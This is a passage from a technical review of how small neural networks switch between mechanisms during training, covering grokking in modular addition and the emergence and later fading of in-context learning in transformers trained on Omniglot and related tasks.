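The excluded loss suggests that the memorizing circuit became superfluous before cleanup began. It rises throughout circuit formation, so by epoch 9,400 the memorizing part can no longer answer the training questions well by itself, while the general circuit increasingly can. Cleanup would then remove a circuit that is no longer useful but still worsens the answers to unseen questions. One of Varma and colleagues' runs also suggests this. The memorizing circuit's contribution to the correct answers was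 about zero by epoch 4,000, but the test loss kept falling, which they attribute to the removal of the circuit's wrong answers on test questions. Their measure tends to underestimate the memorizing circuit, so the timing is approximate.

The model isn't trained on the test questions, so the classification loss can't penalize these wrong answers. Weight decay has to remove the circuit that produces them. At the settings Nanda and colleagues used, a weight that gets no gradient from the loss shrinks to about 1% of its size over the 4,600 epochs of cleanup.

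Four more runs, started from different random weights, went through the same phases. Memorization was complete by about epoch 1,400 in all of them, but the timing of the later phases varied. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on a harder task, combining two reorderings of five objects into one, and again found memorization, circuit formation and cleanup, although the phases partly overlapped.

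### Why the general circuit wins

Once the network answers every training question correctly, it can still lower its loss by making all its logits larger, which makes its correct answers more confident. Larger logits require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorizing circuit, the total loss keeps falling as weight moves from the memorizing circuit to the general one.

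They reduce this to a model with two fixed circuits, whose strengths $w_G$ and $w_M$ training can change:

$$o(x) = w_G\,o_G(x) + w_M\,o_M(x)$$

The general circuit $o_G$ gives a score of 1 to the correct answer on every question. The memorizing circuit $o_M$ does so on training questions but gives its 1 to a wrong answer on test questions. Training minimizes

$$L = L_{class} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\left[\left(w_G^{1/\kappa}P_G\right)^2 + \left(w_M^{1/\kappa}P_M\right)^2\right]$$

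where $L_{class}$ is the usual classification loss and $\alpha$ is the strength of weight decay. $P_G$ and $P_M$ are the weight norms (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) that each circuit needs for logits of a standard size. A smaller $P$ means a more efficient circuit. The exponent comes from simple networks with $\kappa$ layers, in which multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^\kappa$.

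Both circuits give identical scores on the training questions, so $L_{class}$ depends only on the sum $w_G + w_M$. The weight decay term alone determines how that sum is divided between the two weights.

The delay also requires the general circuit to be learned more slowly than the memorizing one. Varma and colleagues modeled this by making each circuit's strength a product of two factors and starting one of the general circuit's factors close to zero. Each factor's gradient is proportional to the other factor, so a tiny starting value makes growth slow. In their simulation with $P_G = 1$ and $P_M = 2$, the general circuit began to grow noticeably at about step 2,500 and then took over. When they made the general circuit less efficient than the memorizing one, it never grew. When both circuits were learned equally fast, the test loss fell along with the training loss and no grokking occurred.

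Whether the memorizing circuit disappears completely depends on $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 2 or more, the cheapest solution gives all the weight to the most efficient circuit and none to the other. If $\kappa$ is less than 2, both keep a share, in the proportion

$$w_i \propto P_i^{-\frac{2\kappa}{2-\kappa}}$$

The simulation used $\kappa = 1.2$, which makes the exponent −3. With $P_M$ twice $P_G$, the memorizing circuit would settle at one eighth of the general circuit's strength and stay there however long training went on. The present loss fully explains this remnant, because a network that had never gone through a memorizing phase would end up with the same ratio. The remnant could still be mistaken for a trace of early training.

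Varma and colleagues use the model to check that these ingredients suffice for grokking, not to predict how real networks behave. Its circuits are fixed lookup tables. In a transformer, the circuits also share weights, so strengthening one can affect the other.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The model assumes that the general circuit is more efficient, and Varma and colleagues explain why it usually should be. A memorizing circuit has to store another answer for every new training question, so it needs more weight to keep its logits at the same size. The general circuit doesn't, because the rule for addition already covers the new question. The memorizing circuit should therefore be more efficient on very small training sets and less efficient on large ones, and the two should be equally efficient at some critical dataset size.

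They tested the reasoning on networks that contained only one of the circuits. Networks trained on random labels could only memorize, since no rule predicts such labels. Networks trained on large datasets were nearly pure adders, with more than 95% of the logits' size coming from the trigonometric solution. As the training set grew, the memorizers needed a larger weight norm to reach the same logits, while the adders needed the same norm at every size. The results varied considerably between random initializations, and the best memorizers were more efficient than the adders.

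The account predicts that grokking should reverse when the training set is smaller than the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 questions until they answered perfectly, then continued training them on only a subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining questions collapsed to near zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%. They call this *ungrokking*. Networks often lose an old skill when they train on something new, but here the only change to the training data was that it had fewer examples. The size at which accuracy collapsed was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the account predicts, because it depends only on which circuit is more efficient. The same was true for most of the other arithmetic and symmetry tasks they tried.

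These experiments can't show whether ungrokking brings back an old memorizing circuit, because the networks had first trained on every question. Nanda and colleagues found that networks that see 60% or more of the questions generalize immediately, without a memorizing phase. So the collapsing networks most likely built a memorizing circuit for the first time, because it had become the more efficient solution. Ungrokking is good evidence that the general circuit needs continued support from the data, but it provides little evidence about whether memorizing circuits survive grokking.

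Near the critical dataset size, both circuits might instead contribute to the output and produce middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call *semi-grokking*. Their theory allows this but doesn't require it. They trained 200 networks, ten for each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 questions. At least six ended with clearly intermediate accuracy, and many others stayed there for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. One network trained on 1,532 questions stayed at about 55% for 10 million epochs, then rose to 100% as its weight norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues speculate that it found a more efficient general circuit that took longer to learn. If so, a more efficient general circuit can displace an earlier one, so general circuits can be transient too.

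The critical size depended on how the network started. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 training questions, while networks that could already add still had about 70% after training on only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds. Training time may explain part of the difference, since some of the networks that started from random weights might have generalized with more epochs. Even so, the gap is the clearest effect of training history in these experiments, as the same amount of data can leave one network adding and another mostly memorizing, depending on what each could do beforehand.

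### What cleanup leaves behind

At the end of training, a small residue remains outside the general circuit. When Nanda and colleagues deleted every component of the logits except the key frequencies, the test loss fell by 70%, from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$. The four additional runs gave similar figures. The residue is therefore slightly harmful, but the model's answers are practically perfect with or without it.

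This residue may not come from memorization. The general circuit's components can only approximate the multiplications it performs, which leaves by-products. In the permutation network, Chughtai and colleagues found that 12% of the variance in the largest group of neurons didn't fit the algorithm, and they suspect this is a side effect of multiplying with simple on-off neurons. Ablating this unexplained part did not affect performance. Comparing the residue on training and test questions could distinguish the two explanations, because only a remnant of memorization would behave differently on the questions the network had trained on.

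The cleanup depends on something that shrinks the weights. Without weight decay, Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok, and their excluded loss didn't rise, so they kept relying on memorization. Weaker weight decay delayed grokking, and stronger weight decay brought it forward. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also produced grokking in some runs, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not.

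With a modulus of 53, there are only 2,809 possible questions, and networks never generalized at the standard weight decay of 1 but did at 5. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorizing so few answers adds little to the weight decay penalty, so removing the memorizing circuit takes stronger weight decay. This seems to conflict with the claim that the strength of weight decay doesn't change which circuit the network ends up using. Both could be true if stronger weight decay only speeds up the switch and the runs at the lower setting were too short.

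The general circuit for addition doesn't depend on an earlier memorizing phase. Networks trained on 60% to 90% of the questions generalized immediately and still learned the trigonometric algorithm. In networks that grok, memorization comes first because it is quicker to learn.

### Networks that keep both

Wrong training labels make the memorizing circuit visible, because no general rule can produce them. *To Grok or Not to Grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) used such labels with a simpler network, a two-layer MLP with 500 hidden neurons that adds modulo 97. The network trained on half of all the questions, and 35% of those had random answers. It had to memorize the wrong answers to reach 100% training accuracy and learn addition to answer the test questions.

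Without weight decay the network did both, with training and test accuracy each close to 100%. To see how, Doshi and colleagues measured how regular each neuron's weights were. A neuron that takes part in the trigonometric solution has weights that follow a wave, so a Fourier transform concentrates them in a single frequency. For the transformed weights $\tilde U_j$ of a neuron, the inverse participation ratio (IPR) is

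$$IPR = \frac{\sum_j |\tilde U_j|^4}{\left(\sum_j |\tilde U_j|^2\right)^2}$$

This measure is 1 if all the weight sits in one frequency and $1/97$ if the weight is spread evenly. The researchers averaged the measure over the three sets of weights attached to each neuron. The trained network had two separate groups of neurons, one with high averages and one with low.

They then deleted neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest IPR. Accuracy on the wrong labels fell steadily, while accuracy on the test questions and the correctly labeled training questions stayed high. Overall training accuracy settled at around 65%, the share of training labels that were correct. Deleting the highest-IPR neurons first lowered test accuracy and left the wrong labels memorized, so the network was using different neurons to generalize and to memorize.

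The pruned low-IPR neurons were not vestigial, since the network used them to fit the wrong labels until the end of training. They also helped the general circuit by cancelling unwanted extra terms that its trigonometric solution produces. Pruning them hardly changes the accuracy, but it has two opposite effects on the test loss, because removing the memorized noise lowers the loss while removing the cancellation raises it.

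Weight decay changes the balance:

| Weight decay | Wrong training labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | memorized | near 100% |
| 5 | partly memorized | near 100% |
| 15 | ignored, and the network gives the true answer | 100% |
| 20 | lost | reaches 100%, then falls to chance as the weights collapse |

At a weight decay of 15, hardly any low-IPR neurons remained. A network regularized this way first reaches high accuracy on both training and test questions. Later it unlearns the wrong labels, and its training accuracy drops suddenly to the share of training labels that are correct. This is the most direct observation of cleanup in these studies. In Nanda and colleagues' networks, the general circuit takes over every question the memorizing circuit had answered, so the switch does not show in training accuracy.

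Even here, some memorization remains. At a weight decay of 5, pruning the *general* neurons raised accuracy on the wrong labels, so the network still held memorized answers that those neurons had been suppressing. At 15, pruning them produced only a small increase, near the very end. But for wrongly labeled training questions, the logits still had two peaks, a higher one at the true answer and a faint one at the false label from the training set.

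Batch normalization, which besides normalizing activity learns how strongly to pass on each neuron's activity, left more behind. In Doshi and colleagues' networks, it turned down the low-IPR neurons without eliminating them, even when the network ignored all the wrong labels. These muted neurons are the best candidates for vestigial components in the arithmetic experiments, because they are still there but the network's answers barely depend on them. Doshi and colleagues identified them from their weights in the finished network. To confirm that they are vestigial, researchers would have to follow individual neurons through training and show that the muted ones had memorized wrong labels before the network turned them down.

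These networks could generalize without weight decay, unlike those of Nanda and colleagues, probably because the set-up was different. Doshi and colleagues mostly used a squared-error loss and neurons that square their input, and found that their networks needed more regularization with the more common cross-entropy loss or with ordinary ReLU neurons. How much of a memorizing circuit survives therefore depends on details unrelated to arithmetic, such as the loss function and the type of neuron.

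### Frequencies that lose out

The general circuit is a set of parallel circuits, one for each frequency. Since $k$ and $113-k$ give the same cosine, there are 56 possible frequencies. The main network of Nanda and colleagues kept five of them, and ablating any of the rest did not harm its performance. Four other networks with the same architecture kept three or four each, with little overlap between the sets.

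Because 113 is prime, no frequency is better than another for the task. The task can explain why a network uses waves and why it needs several, but not why one network uses frequency 14 and another uses frequency 17. Varma and colleagues note that the frequencies a network ends up using are typically those that were strongest in its random initial weights.

The main network's embedding contained six frequencies of substantial size, but later layers made significant use of only five. The sixth probably still receives some gradient, and so has some minor use, because by epoch 40,000 weight decay this strong would have almost erased an embedding component that had been idle since cleanup. It may be what remains of a circuit that began to form and lost the competition. Tracking it through the checkpoints would show whether later layers ever used it more.

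The permutation task contains a clearer case of an early circuit that stayed. In this task, *irreducible representations* take the place of frequencies. They are basic ways of writing permutations as matrices so that multiplying two matrices combines the permutations. Chughtai and colleagues' main network ended up using two of them. The sign representation, which records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, appeared around epoch 250. The standard representation, which is enough to solve the task completely, appeared around epoch 50,000.

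The sign circuit still occupied 7 of the 128 neurons at the end of training. Ablating its output raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 0.0009, whereas ablating the standard circuit's output raised it to 7.55. The network could give nearly perfect answers without its oldest general circuit, but that circuit still made a measurable contribution, so it is better described as an early mechanism in minor use than as a vestige. Across 50 runs, the sign representation was consistently among the first to appear, but which other representations appeared, and how many, depended on the random starting weights.

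### Weighing the explanations

Other researchers have explained grokking without circuit efficiency. Millidge (2022) suggested that the network wanders at random among solutions that fit the training set until it finds one that generalizes. Restricted loss counts against this, because it falls smoothly for thousands of epochs before the jump. Thilak and colleagues (2022) pointed to "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss during training. Many of the one-layer networks of Nanda and colleagues grokked without these spikes, so they can't be necessary when there is weight decay.

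The efficiency account has the strongest support because Varma and colleagues used it to predict ungrokking before they observed it, and also to predict that the threshold wouldn't depend on weight decay. Its main gap is that it doesn't explain why some networks grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues speculate that gradient descent itself also favors general solutions, which would add to the effect of weight decay, but they did not test this.

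The 2026 preprint *Spectral Edge Dynamics* sorts circuits into those that survive, those destroyed in a phase transition and those destroyed by weight decay. The experiments above don't support such sharp distinctions. In modular addition, the two kinds of destruction are hard to tell apart because weight decay removes the memorizing circuit, and that removal produces the transition. The neurons muted under batch normalization and the wrong labels that networks still store while answering correctly don't clearly belong to any of the three groups. A classification is also weaker evidence about what happens to a memorizing circuit than ablations or predictions made in advance.

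All of these results come from tasks with one exact rule, where an efficient general solution competes with a less efficient memorized one and there are no solutions in between. Varma and colleagues expect language models to contain many kinds of circuit, with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies. An early mechanism in a language model may not have a single successor that makes it unnecessary, and its disappearance may not coincide with a sudden jump in accuracy.

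## In-context learning that appears and then fades

A network that groks memorizes its training examples first and finds a general rule later. Small transformers that label images can develop in the opposite order. For a long stretch of training, they use in-context learning (ICL), working out a label from the examples in their prompt. This also works for characters and labels they have never seen together. After much longer training, they switch to in-weights learning (IWL), answering from associations that training has stored in the weights.

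### A task with two solutions

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues studied which features of training data lead a transformer to learn in context without being trained specifically to do so. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence has eight drawings, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth drawing, the query, whose label the network has to give. Every character keeps the same label throughout training.

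In a "bursty" sequence, the query's character appears three times among the eight examples. A second character also appears three times, so the network can't succeed by repeating the most common label. It can either find the drawings that match the query and copy their label, or recall the character's label from training. Burstiness imitates language, where a rare word that occurs once in a text is likely to occur again soon. In a non-bursty sequence, the eight examples are random, so the query's character is usually missing and the network has to recall the label.

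Both strategies give the right answer on bursty training sequences, so researchers need special test sequences to tell them apart. For example, training might always pair character X with 23 and character Y with 24.

| Test | Examples in the prompt | What the answer for a new drawing of X reveals |
|---|---|---|
| ICL | X labeled 0 and Y labeled 1, four times each | 0 requires reading the prompt |
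| IWL | eight other characters with their usual labels | 23 requires memory |
| Flipped | X labeled 24 and Y labeled 23, four times each | 24 means ICL, 23 means IWL |
| Copy | as in the IWL test, but one wrong character has the label 23 | 23 requires memory, but the prompt narrows the choice |

The ICL test counts only the network's scores for the labels 0 and 1, so guessing is right 50% of the time. In the IWL test, guessing is right about once in 1,600 tries. Chan, Santoro and colleagues used these two tests, and later work added the other two.

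ICL grew stronger, and IWL weaker, as the share of bursty sequences increased. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did a further increase to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the drawings. Recurrent networks of the same size did not learn in context from the same data. When some sequences were not bursty, some transformers leaned towards ICL early on and then moved to IWL. The shift is unsurprising in that case, because ICL can't solve the non-bursty sequences.

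### Training a hundred times longer

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, ruled out that explanation by making every training sequence bursty, so that ICL alone could solve the whole task. The earlier experiments had shown no sign of ICL fading under these conditions, but they had ended after 500,000 steps, before ICL peaked. Singh and colleagues trained the same kind of network for up to 50 million steps.

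The network was a transformer with 12 layers, eight attention heads per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream. A small ResNet, trained together with the transformer, turned the drawings into vectors. Accuracy on the ICL test peaked some time after step 500,000, then fell gradually until the ability had disappeared. Over the same period, accuracy on the IWL test rose slowly and the training loss kept falling, so a developer monitoring only the loss would not have noticed that ICL was fading.

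Each step used 32 sequences, so a run of 50 million steps contains 1.6 billion. Each of the 1,600 characters is the query about 10,000 times by step 500,000 and about a million times by the end of the run. The sequences hardly ever repeat, since more than $10^{27}$ are possible, so the network was memorizing which label goes with each character rather than whole sequences.

Changes to the network and the data affected the height of the peak and the speed of the decline differently.

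| Change | Peak of ICL accuracy | Decline afterward |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | no clear trend, lower with 18 layers than with 12 | about the same |
| Wider residual stream | higher | slower |
| 12,800 characters instead of 1,600 | higher | slower |
| 20 drawings per character instead of 10 | higher | faster |
| Moderately unequal character frequencies | much later | slow |
| Extremely unequal character frequencies | no ICL | none to observe |

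The two unequal distributions follow Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the character at rank $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. The moderate one has $\alpha = 1$, roughly the skew of words in natural language, and the extreme one has $\alpha = 2$. When Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained networks on data with $\alpha = 1$, the networks recalled the common characters from memory and still learned new ones from the prompt. Singh and colleagues also found both abilities together at this setting, but only because training stopped early enough.

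Adding characters helped in-context learning more than adding drawings of each character. With 256,000 drawings in both cases, 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each gave a higher peak and a slower decline than 1,600 characters with 160 drawings each.

Wider networks kept ICL longer, a result that is harder to interpret. To test the two abilities separately, Singh and colleagues trained some networks on sequences that only ICL could solve and others on sequences that only IWL could solve. Extra width consistently helped IWL but not ICL, so if fading depended only on how quickly a network can memorize, wider networks should have lost ICL sooner. Singh and colleagues conclude that ICL and IWL compete for room in the residual stream, and that a wider stream reduces this competition.

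Penalizing large weights had the strongest effect. Singh and colleagues used L2 regularization, which adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a coefficient, to the loss. ICL faded without the penalty, but strengthening it slowed the fading until ICL lasted to the end of the runs, while IWL rose and then fell. At coefficients above 0.0001, ICL faded again and IWL never developed, probably because the penalty was too strong for the network to learn the task well.

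### Three explanations

An account of fading has to explain why ICL forms first and why it doesn't last. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, attribute the order to learning speed. They simplified the task to random vectors, each labeled +1 or −1. The prompt contained 100 labeled vectors, including an exact copy of the query. Their network had one attention layer followed by an MLP.

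To analyze it, they assumed that the MLP does all the memorizing and the attention head does all the ICL, and that their outputs simply add up. The head's contribution to the score for the label +1 is

$$z_{ATT} = \sum_j \frac{e^{\beta\, x_j \cdot x_q}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\, x_k \cdot x_q}}\; w\,\ell_j$$

where $x_q$ is the query, $x_j$ an example and $\ell_j$ its label. The number $\beta$ sets how sharply the head focuses on the matching example, and $w$ sets how strongly it passes on that example's label. Training has to increase both.

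The MLP and the attention head influence each other only through the loss. If the MLP finishes memorizing first, hardly any error remains to train the attention head, and ICL never forms. In this model, the time ICL needs grows with the length of the prompt, while the time memorizing needs grows roughly as the number of items to the power 0.7. ICL therefore forms when there are many items, and in the full network the switch from memorization to ICL came at about 10,000 items. The theory predicts that this threshold rises with prompt length to the power 1.43, and Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41.

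Once ICL works, little error is left, so memorization slows down dramatically but doesn't stop. The loss is then approximately

$$L \approx c\,e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of an L2 penalty on $w$, and $c$ starts near 1 and shrinks towards zero as the MLP memorizes the items. The loss is lowest where $w e^{w} = c/\lambda$. When $\lambda = 0.001$ and $c = 1$, $w$ is about 5.2 and the attention head alone assigns the correct label a probability of about 99.5%. When $c$ has fallen to 0.001, $w$ is about 0.6 and the probability is about 64%, although the formula is only rough when $w$ is this small. As memorization nears completion, the penalty removes the head's contribution. If $\lambda$ is zero, $w$ keeps growing and ICL stays.

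Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, explain the change by which strategy makes smaller errors. (Bryan Chan, their first author, is not the Stephanie Chan of the 2022 experiments.) In their theoretical model, a network holds one predictor that uses only memory and another that uses only the prompt, and it learns for each input which one to trust. The error from memory shrinks as the network sees an item more often. For an item seen $N_x$ times, with $C$ possible labels, the avoidable part of the error is about

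$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log N_x}{N_x}$$

The error from the prompt can't shrink in this way because softmax attention always gives some weight to examples that don't match the query, and their labels add error to the answer. With two labels and eight examples, one of them irrelevant, the model's limit on how sharply attention can focus leaves an error of at least about 0.02. By the formula above, memory would become more accurate than the prompt after roughly a hundred encounters with the item. This explains why ICL appears when there are many rare classes, and why it fades, even without regularization, as the network sees each class more often.

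The third explanation is circuit efficiency, which Varma and colleagues developed for grokking. If the ICL circuit produces the same scores with smaller weights than the memorizing circuit does, weight decay should preserve ICL. Singh and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their L2 experiments and compare the fading of ICL to grokking in reverse.

### Experiments that separate them

All three explanations predict that ICL lasts longer when there are more classes. With more classes, memorization takes longer, each class appears less often, and storing the answers requires larger weights. The results for 12,800 characters therefore don't favor any of them. Regularization is more informative because the explanations make different predictions about its effect.

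| Explanation | No penalty on weights | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Learning speed | ICL stays | ICL fades if the penalty acts mainly on attention |
| Prediction error | ICL fades once memory is more accurate | no clear prediction |
| Circuit efficiency | no clear prediction | ICL stays if its circuit needs smaller weights |
| Observed in the Omniglot networks | ICL fades | ICL stays, unless the penalty is very strong |

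ICL faded even without a penalty, which contradicts the learning-speed account, at least as a general explanation. In Nguyen and Reddy's own network, ICL faded only when they regularized the attention head more heavily than the MLP. They suggest that a single penalty affects the circuits of a larger network in ways that are hard to separate. That might explain why L2 preserved ICL in the Omniglot networks, but not why ICL faded without a penalty.

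A difference between the tasks may account for the disagreement. In Nguyen and Reddy's task the prompt contains an exact copy of the query, so the head can keep sharpening its focus until the other examples have almost no influence. Relying on the prompt then adds almost no error. In Omniglot the matching examples are generally other drawings of the same character, so the match is imperfect. Singh and colleagues suspected that this imperfect match eventually makes IWL preferable, which is close to the prediction-error account. Running the simple network without regularization on noisy copies of the query would test this explanation directly.

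Singh and colleagues also applied weight decay to separate parts of their network. ICL still faded with decay only on the attention layers, but it lasted longer with decay only on the MLP layers or only on the ResNet that processes the drawings. This suggests that the memorized labels depend on the MLPs and the ResNet, and that ICL survives if IWL is held back. The result for the attention layers is less informative, since ICL also fades without any decay.

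Another experiment supported the prediction-error account. Chan, Chen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to classify noisy vectors, with five common classes and five rare ones. ICL weakened as the number of training examples grew, and sooner for the common classes. When they doubled the noise, which makes the labels harder to memorize, ICL no longer faded. With 95 rare classes instead of five, it lasted longer but still faded.

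These experiments compare separate networks, each trained for 50,000 updates on between 64 and about a million examples. They show that more varied data can lead to IWL instead of ICL, but they don't follow one network as it loses ICL over time. One in ten training prompts also lacked a relevant example, which made memorization useful in a way that it is not in the all-bursty Omniglot task. Chan, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not settle what happens when ICL and IWL could perform equally well.

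*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) supports part of each account. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The network can estimate the chain's statistics from the prompt with an induction head, or it can recognize which chain it is seeing and recall that chain's probabilities. Recognition predicts well from a shorter prompt.

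Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorized them without ever forming an induction head. With more chains, the induction head formed first, and in a middle range of chain counts, memorization later replaced it. Gibson and colleagues showed that which comes first depends on how fast the network learns each one. When they slowed the learning of the induction circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they gave a late part of the network the identity of the current chain, which makes memorizing easier, the threshold rose tenfold.

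The length of the induction phase depends on the number of chains as well as on speed. Memorization is eventually the better solution, because only it can bring the training loss below what the best use of the prompt allows. Gibson and colleagues found that the duration of the induction phase grows as $(K_2 - K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of chains and $K_2$ is about 7,000. Going from 3,500 chains to 6,300 would make the phase 25 times longer. The researchers hypothesize that above 7,000 chains, the network can't store and retrieve the chains reliably and keeps its induction head indefinitely. This is an extrapolation, because a network that still uses its induction head might memorize the chains with more training.

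The experiments suggest that prediction error explains the fading and learning speed explains the order. Weight penalties can shift the outcome in either direction, depending on which part of the network they affect most. Efficiency explains the L2 results well, but it can't be the main cause of the decline, which also occurs without any penalty.

### A network whose weights can be read

The Omniglot networks are too complicated for researchers to tell from the weights what has changed. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) reproduced the effect in a network with a single attention layer and an MLP. Each prompt contains 30 labeled points on a sphere and a query point. Each point has the label of the nearest of five class vectors, which the network never sees.

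In this task ICL has a known algorithm. Suppose a simple classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent on the labeled points in the prompt. Its score for each class is then a sum over the points with that label, in which each point counts in proportion to its similarity to the query. Dragutinović and colleagues proved that a softmax attention layer can compute a version of this, with predicted label probabilities

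$$\hat y = \text{softmax}\left(c_\eta \sum_i y_i\, \frac{e^{s\, x_i\cdot x_q}}{\sum_j e^{s\, x_j\cdot x_q}}\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of point $x_i$, written as a list with a 1 for its class and 0 elsewhere. The constant $s$ sets how near a point must be to count, and $c_\eta$ sets how confident the answer is. The network implements this algorithm with query and key matrices that compare only the points' positions, and value and output matrices that copy only their labels. The researchers call it kernel gradient descent because it measures similarity with a nonlinear function of distance instead of a dot product. The gradient descent happens as the network processes a prompt, not during training.

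To make memorization possible, they drew all the training prompts from only $m$ sets of class vectors. With $m = 2$, the network memorized almost immediately. With 4, 8 or 16 sets, ICL appeared and later faded. With 512 or 2,048, it was much more persistent.

For $m = 16$, the weights at the peak of ICL resembled the gradient-descent construction, with some noise that the researchers think comes from the emerging memorizing mechanism. By the end of training, the weights no longer resembled it. Over the same period, accuracy on the 16 training sets kept improving while accuracy on new sets declined, so training still favored the change.

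This is stronger evidence than a falling test score because it shows that the attention layer itself had changed. But the final weights are hard to interpret, because the MLP processes the layer's output and may have changed what that output means. The network also has only one attention layer, whereas in a deeper network IWL could develop elsewhere and leave the old heads intact.

### Preventing the loss

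L2 regularization preserved ICL in the Omniglot networks, but left them with little or no IWL. Stopping training at the right moment can preserve both, but this requires measuring ICL and knowing when to stop. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) propose controlling the balance by making a network forget its embedding weights during training. The embeddings hold what the network has learned about individual tokens, so erasing them should disrupt memorized associations. A mechanism that matches and copies can work with any embeddings that distinguish one token from another. Forgetting therefore targets IWL more directly than a penalty on all the weights.

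### Language models trained on text

As a step towards language, Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with token embeddings from four Llama language models, grouped into 3,200 classes of five similar tokens. The sequences were still pairs of items and labels, not text. ICL did not always emerge, but whenever it did, it faded, and sooner than with drawings. They suggest that natural language delays the fading because it has a large vocabulary and many rare words, which would explain why the fading had not been documented in large language models.

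Under these theories, ICL could fade later or not at all. In Nguyen and Reddy's analysis, if item frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1 or less, the network never finishes memorizing the rare items, and the remaining error sustains ICL. Gibson and colleagues' upper threshold would have a similar effect if the variety in text exceeds what a model can store.

Two results show ICL weakening in real language models, although both involve a change of training data. Chan, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, Google's 1.8-billion-parameter model, on eight questions about where certain people live. They then gave it prompts saying that a person lived in a different city. The original model always answered with the city in the prompt, while the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorized one. This shows that memory can override the prompt for particular facts, but not that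 the model had lost a general ability.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a broader loss, measured with the Copain benchmark. In Copain, a model must infer each task, such as picking the alphabetically first character, from examples alone. When researchers continued a model's training but switched abruptly to a new language, its ICL could collapse almost completely within 2,000 steps. This looks more like ordinary forgetting than the slow replacement in the Omniglot networks, where the data stayed the same, because the loss was fast and followed a sudden change of data.

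In language models, it is also less clear which mechanism would be replacing which. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) cautions that findings from synthetic data and very small transformers are hard to carry over to models trained on web text. In its experiments, language models were worse at continuing a pattern when the pattern consisted of rarer tokens. A pure match-and-copy mechanism would work equally well on any tokens, so ICL in these models seems to depend partly on information stored in the weights about particular tokens.

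### When the behavior has gone

A network that scores 50% on the ICL test may have lost its matching mechanism, or it may still have one whose output no longer decides the answer. The choice of test also affects when ICL appears to fade. Singh and colleagues ran additional tests on fixed features from a pretrained image network. With 12,800 characters, accuracy on the flipped test rose above 50% and then declined while the standard ICL test did not yet show any loss, so the network was already relying less on context and more on memory when the two conflicted.

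The networks did better in the copy test than in the plain IWL test, and their accuracy began to rise earlier. They used labels from the prompt even when the matching character was absent. The strategy that replaces ICL may therefore still use information from the prompt, possibly through part of the ICL mechanism.

Gibson and colleagues found that only part of the induction circuit's behavior disappears in their Markov-chain networks. After the switch to memory, the second layer no longer searches for earlier occurrences of the current symbol, but the first layer still attends to the previous symbol, and the memorizing circuit uses that information. The first layer's attention doesn't depend on an earlier induction phase, because networks trained on few chains develop it without ever forming an induction head. Finding out what survives in the image-label task also requires examining the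 inside of a network after ICL has faded, as *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) does.

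## Induction heads reused by a later strategy

When in-context learning (ICL) fades from a network, the attention heads that carried it out could disappear, go unused or take on another task. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the fading in a network small enough to analyze in detail. The strategy that replaced ICL used the same second-layer induction heads, whose function hardly changed. "Coopetition" is a game theory term for cooperation between rivals.

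### A smaller network with the same history

The network has two layers of eight attention heads, no MLP blocks, and a 64-dimensional residual stream. An image network pretrained on ImageNet turns the Omniglot drawings into vectors. The training data contain 12,800 classes with 20 drawings each.

A training sequence contains only two labeled drawings before the query, and one of them always shows the query's character. As before, each character keeps the same label throughout training, so the model can either read the query's label from the prompt or memorize it. The four kinds of test are the same as in the earlier Omniglot experiments. In the examples below, training always pairs character X with label 23, Y with 24, Z with 57 and W with 80.

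| Test | Example prompt | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| ICL | X 0, Y 1, query X | 0 requires reading the prompt |
| IWL | Z 57, W 80, query X | 23 requires pure memory |
| CIWL | Z 23, W 80, query X | 23 requires memory, but the prompt contains the label |
| Flip | X 24, Y 23, query X | 24 means ICL, 23 means CIWL |

Context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) is a hybrid of ICL and in-weights learning (IWL) in which the weights associate the query with a label and the network picks that label from those in the prompt. The CIWL test is the same as the earlier copy test. Chance accuracy is 50% on every test except IWL, where it is about 0.008% because the network chooses among all 12,800 labels.

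### What replaces in-context learning

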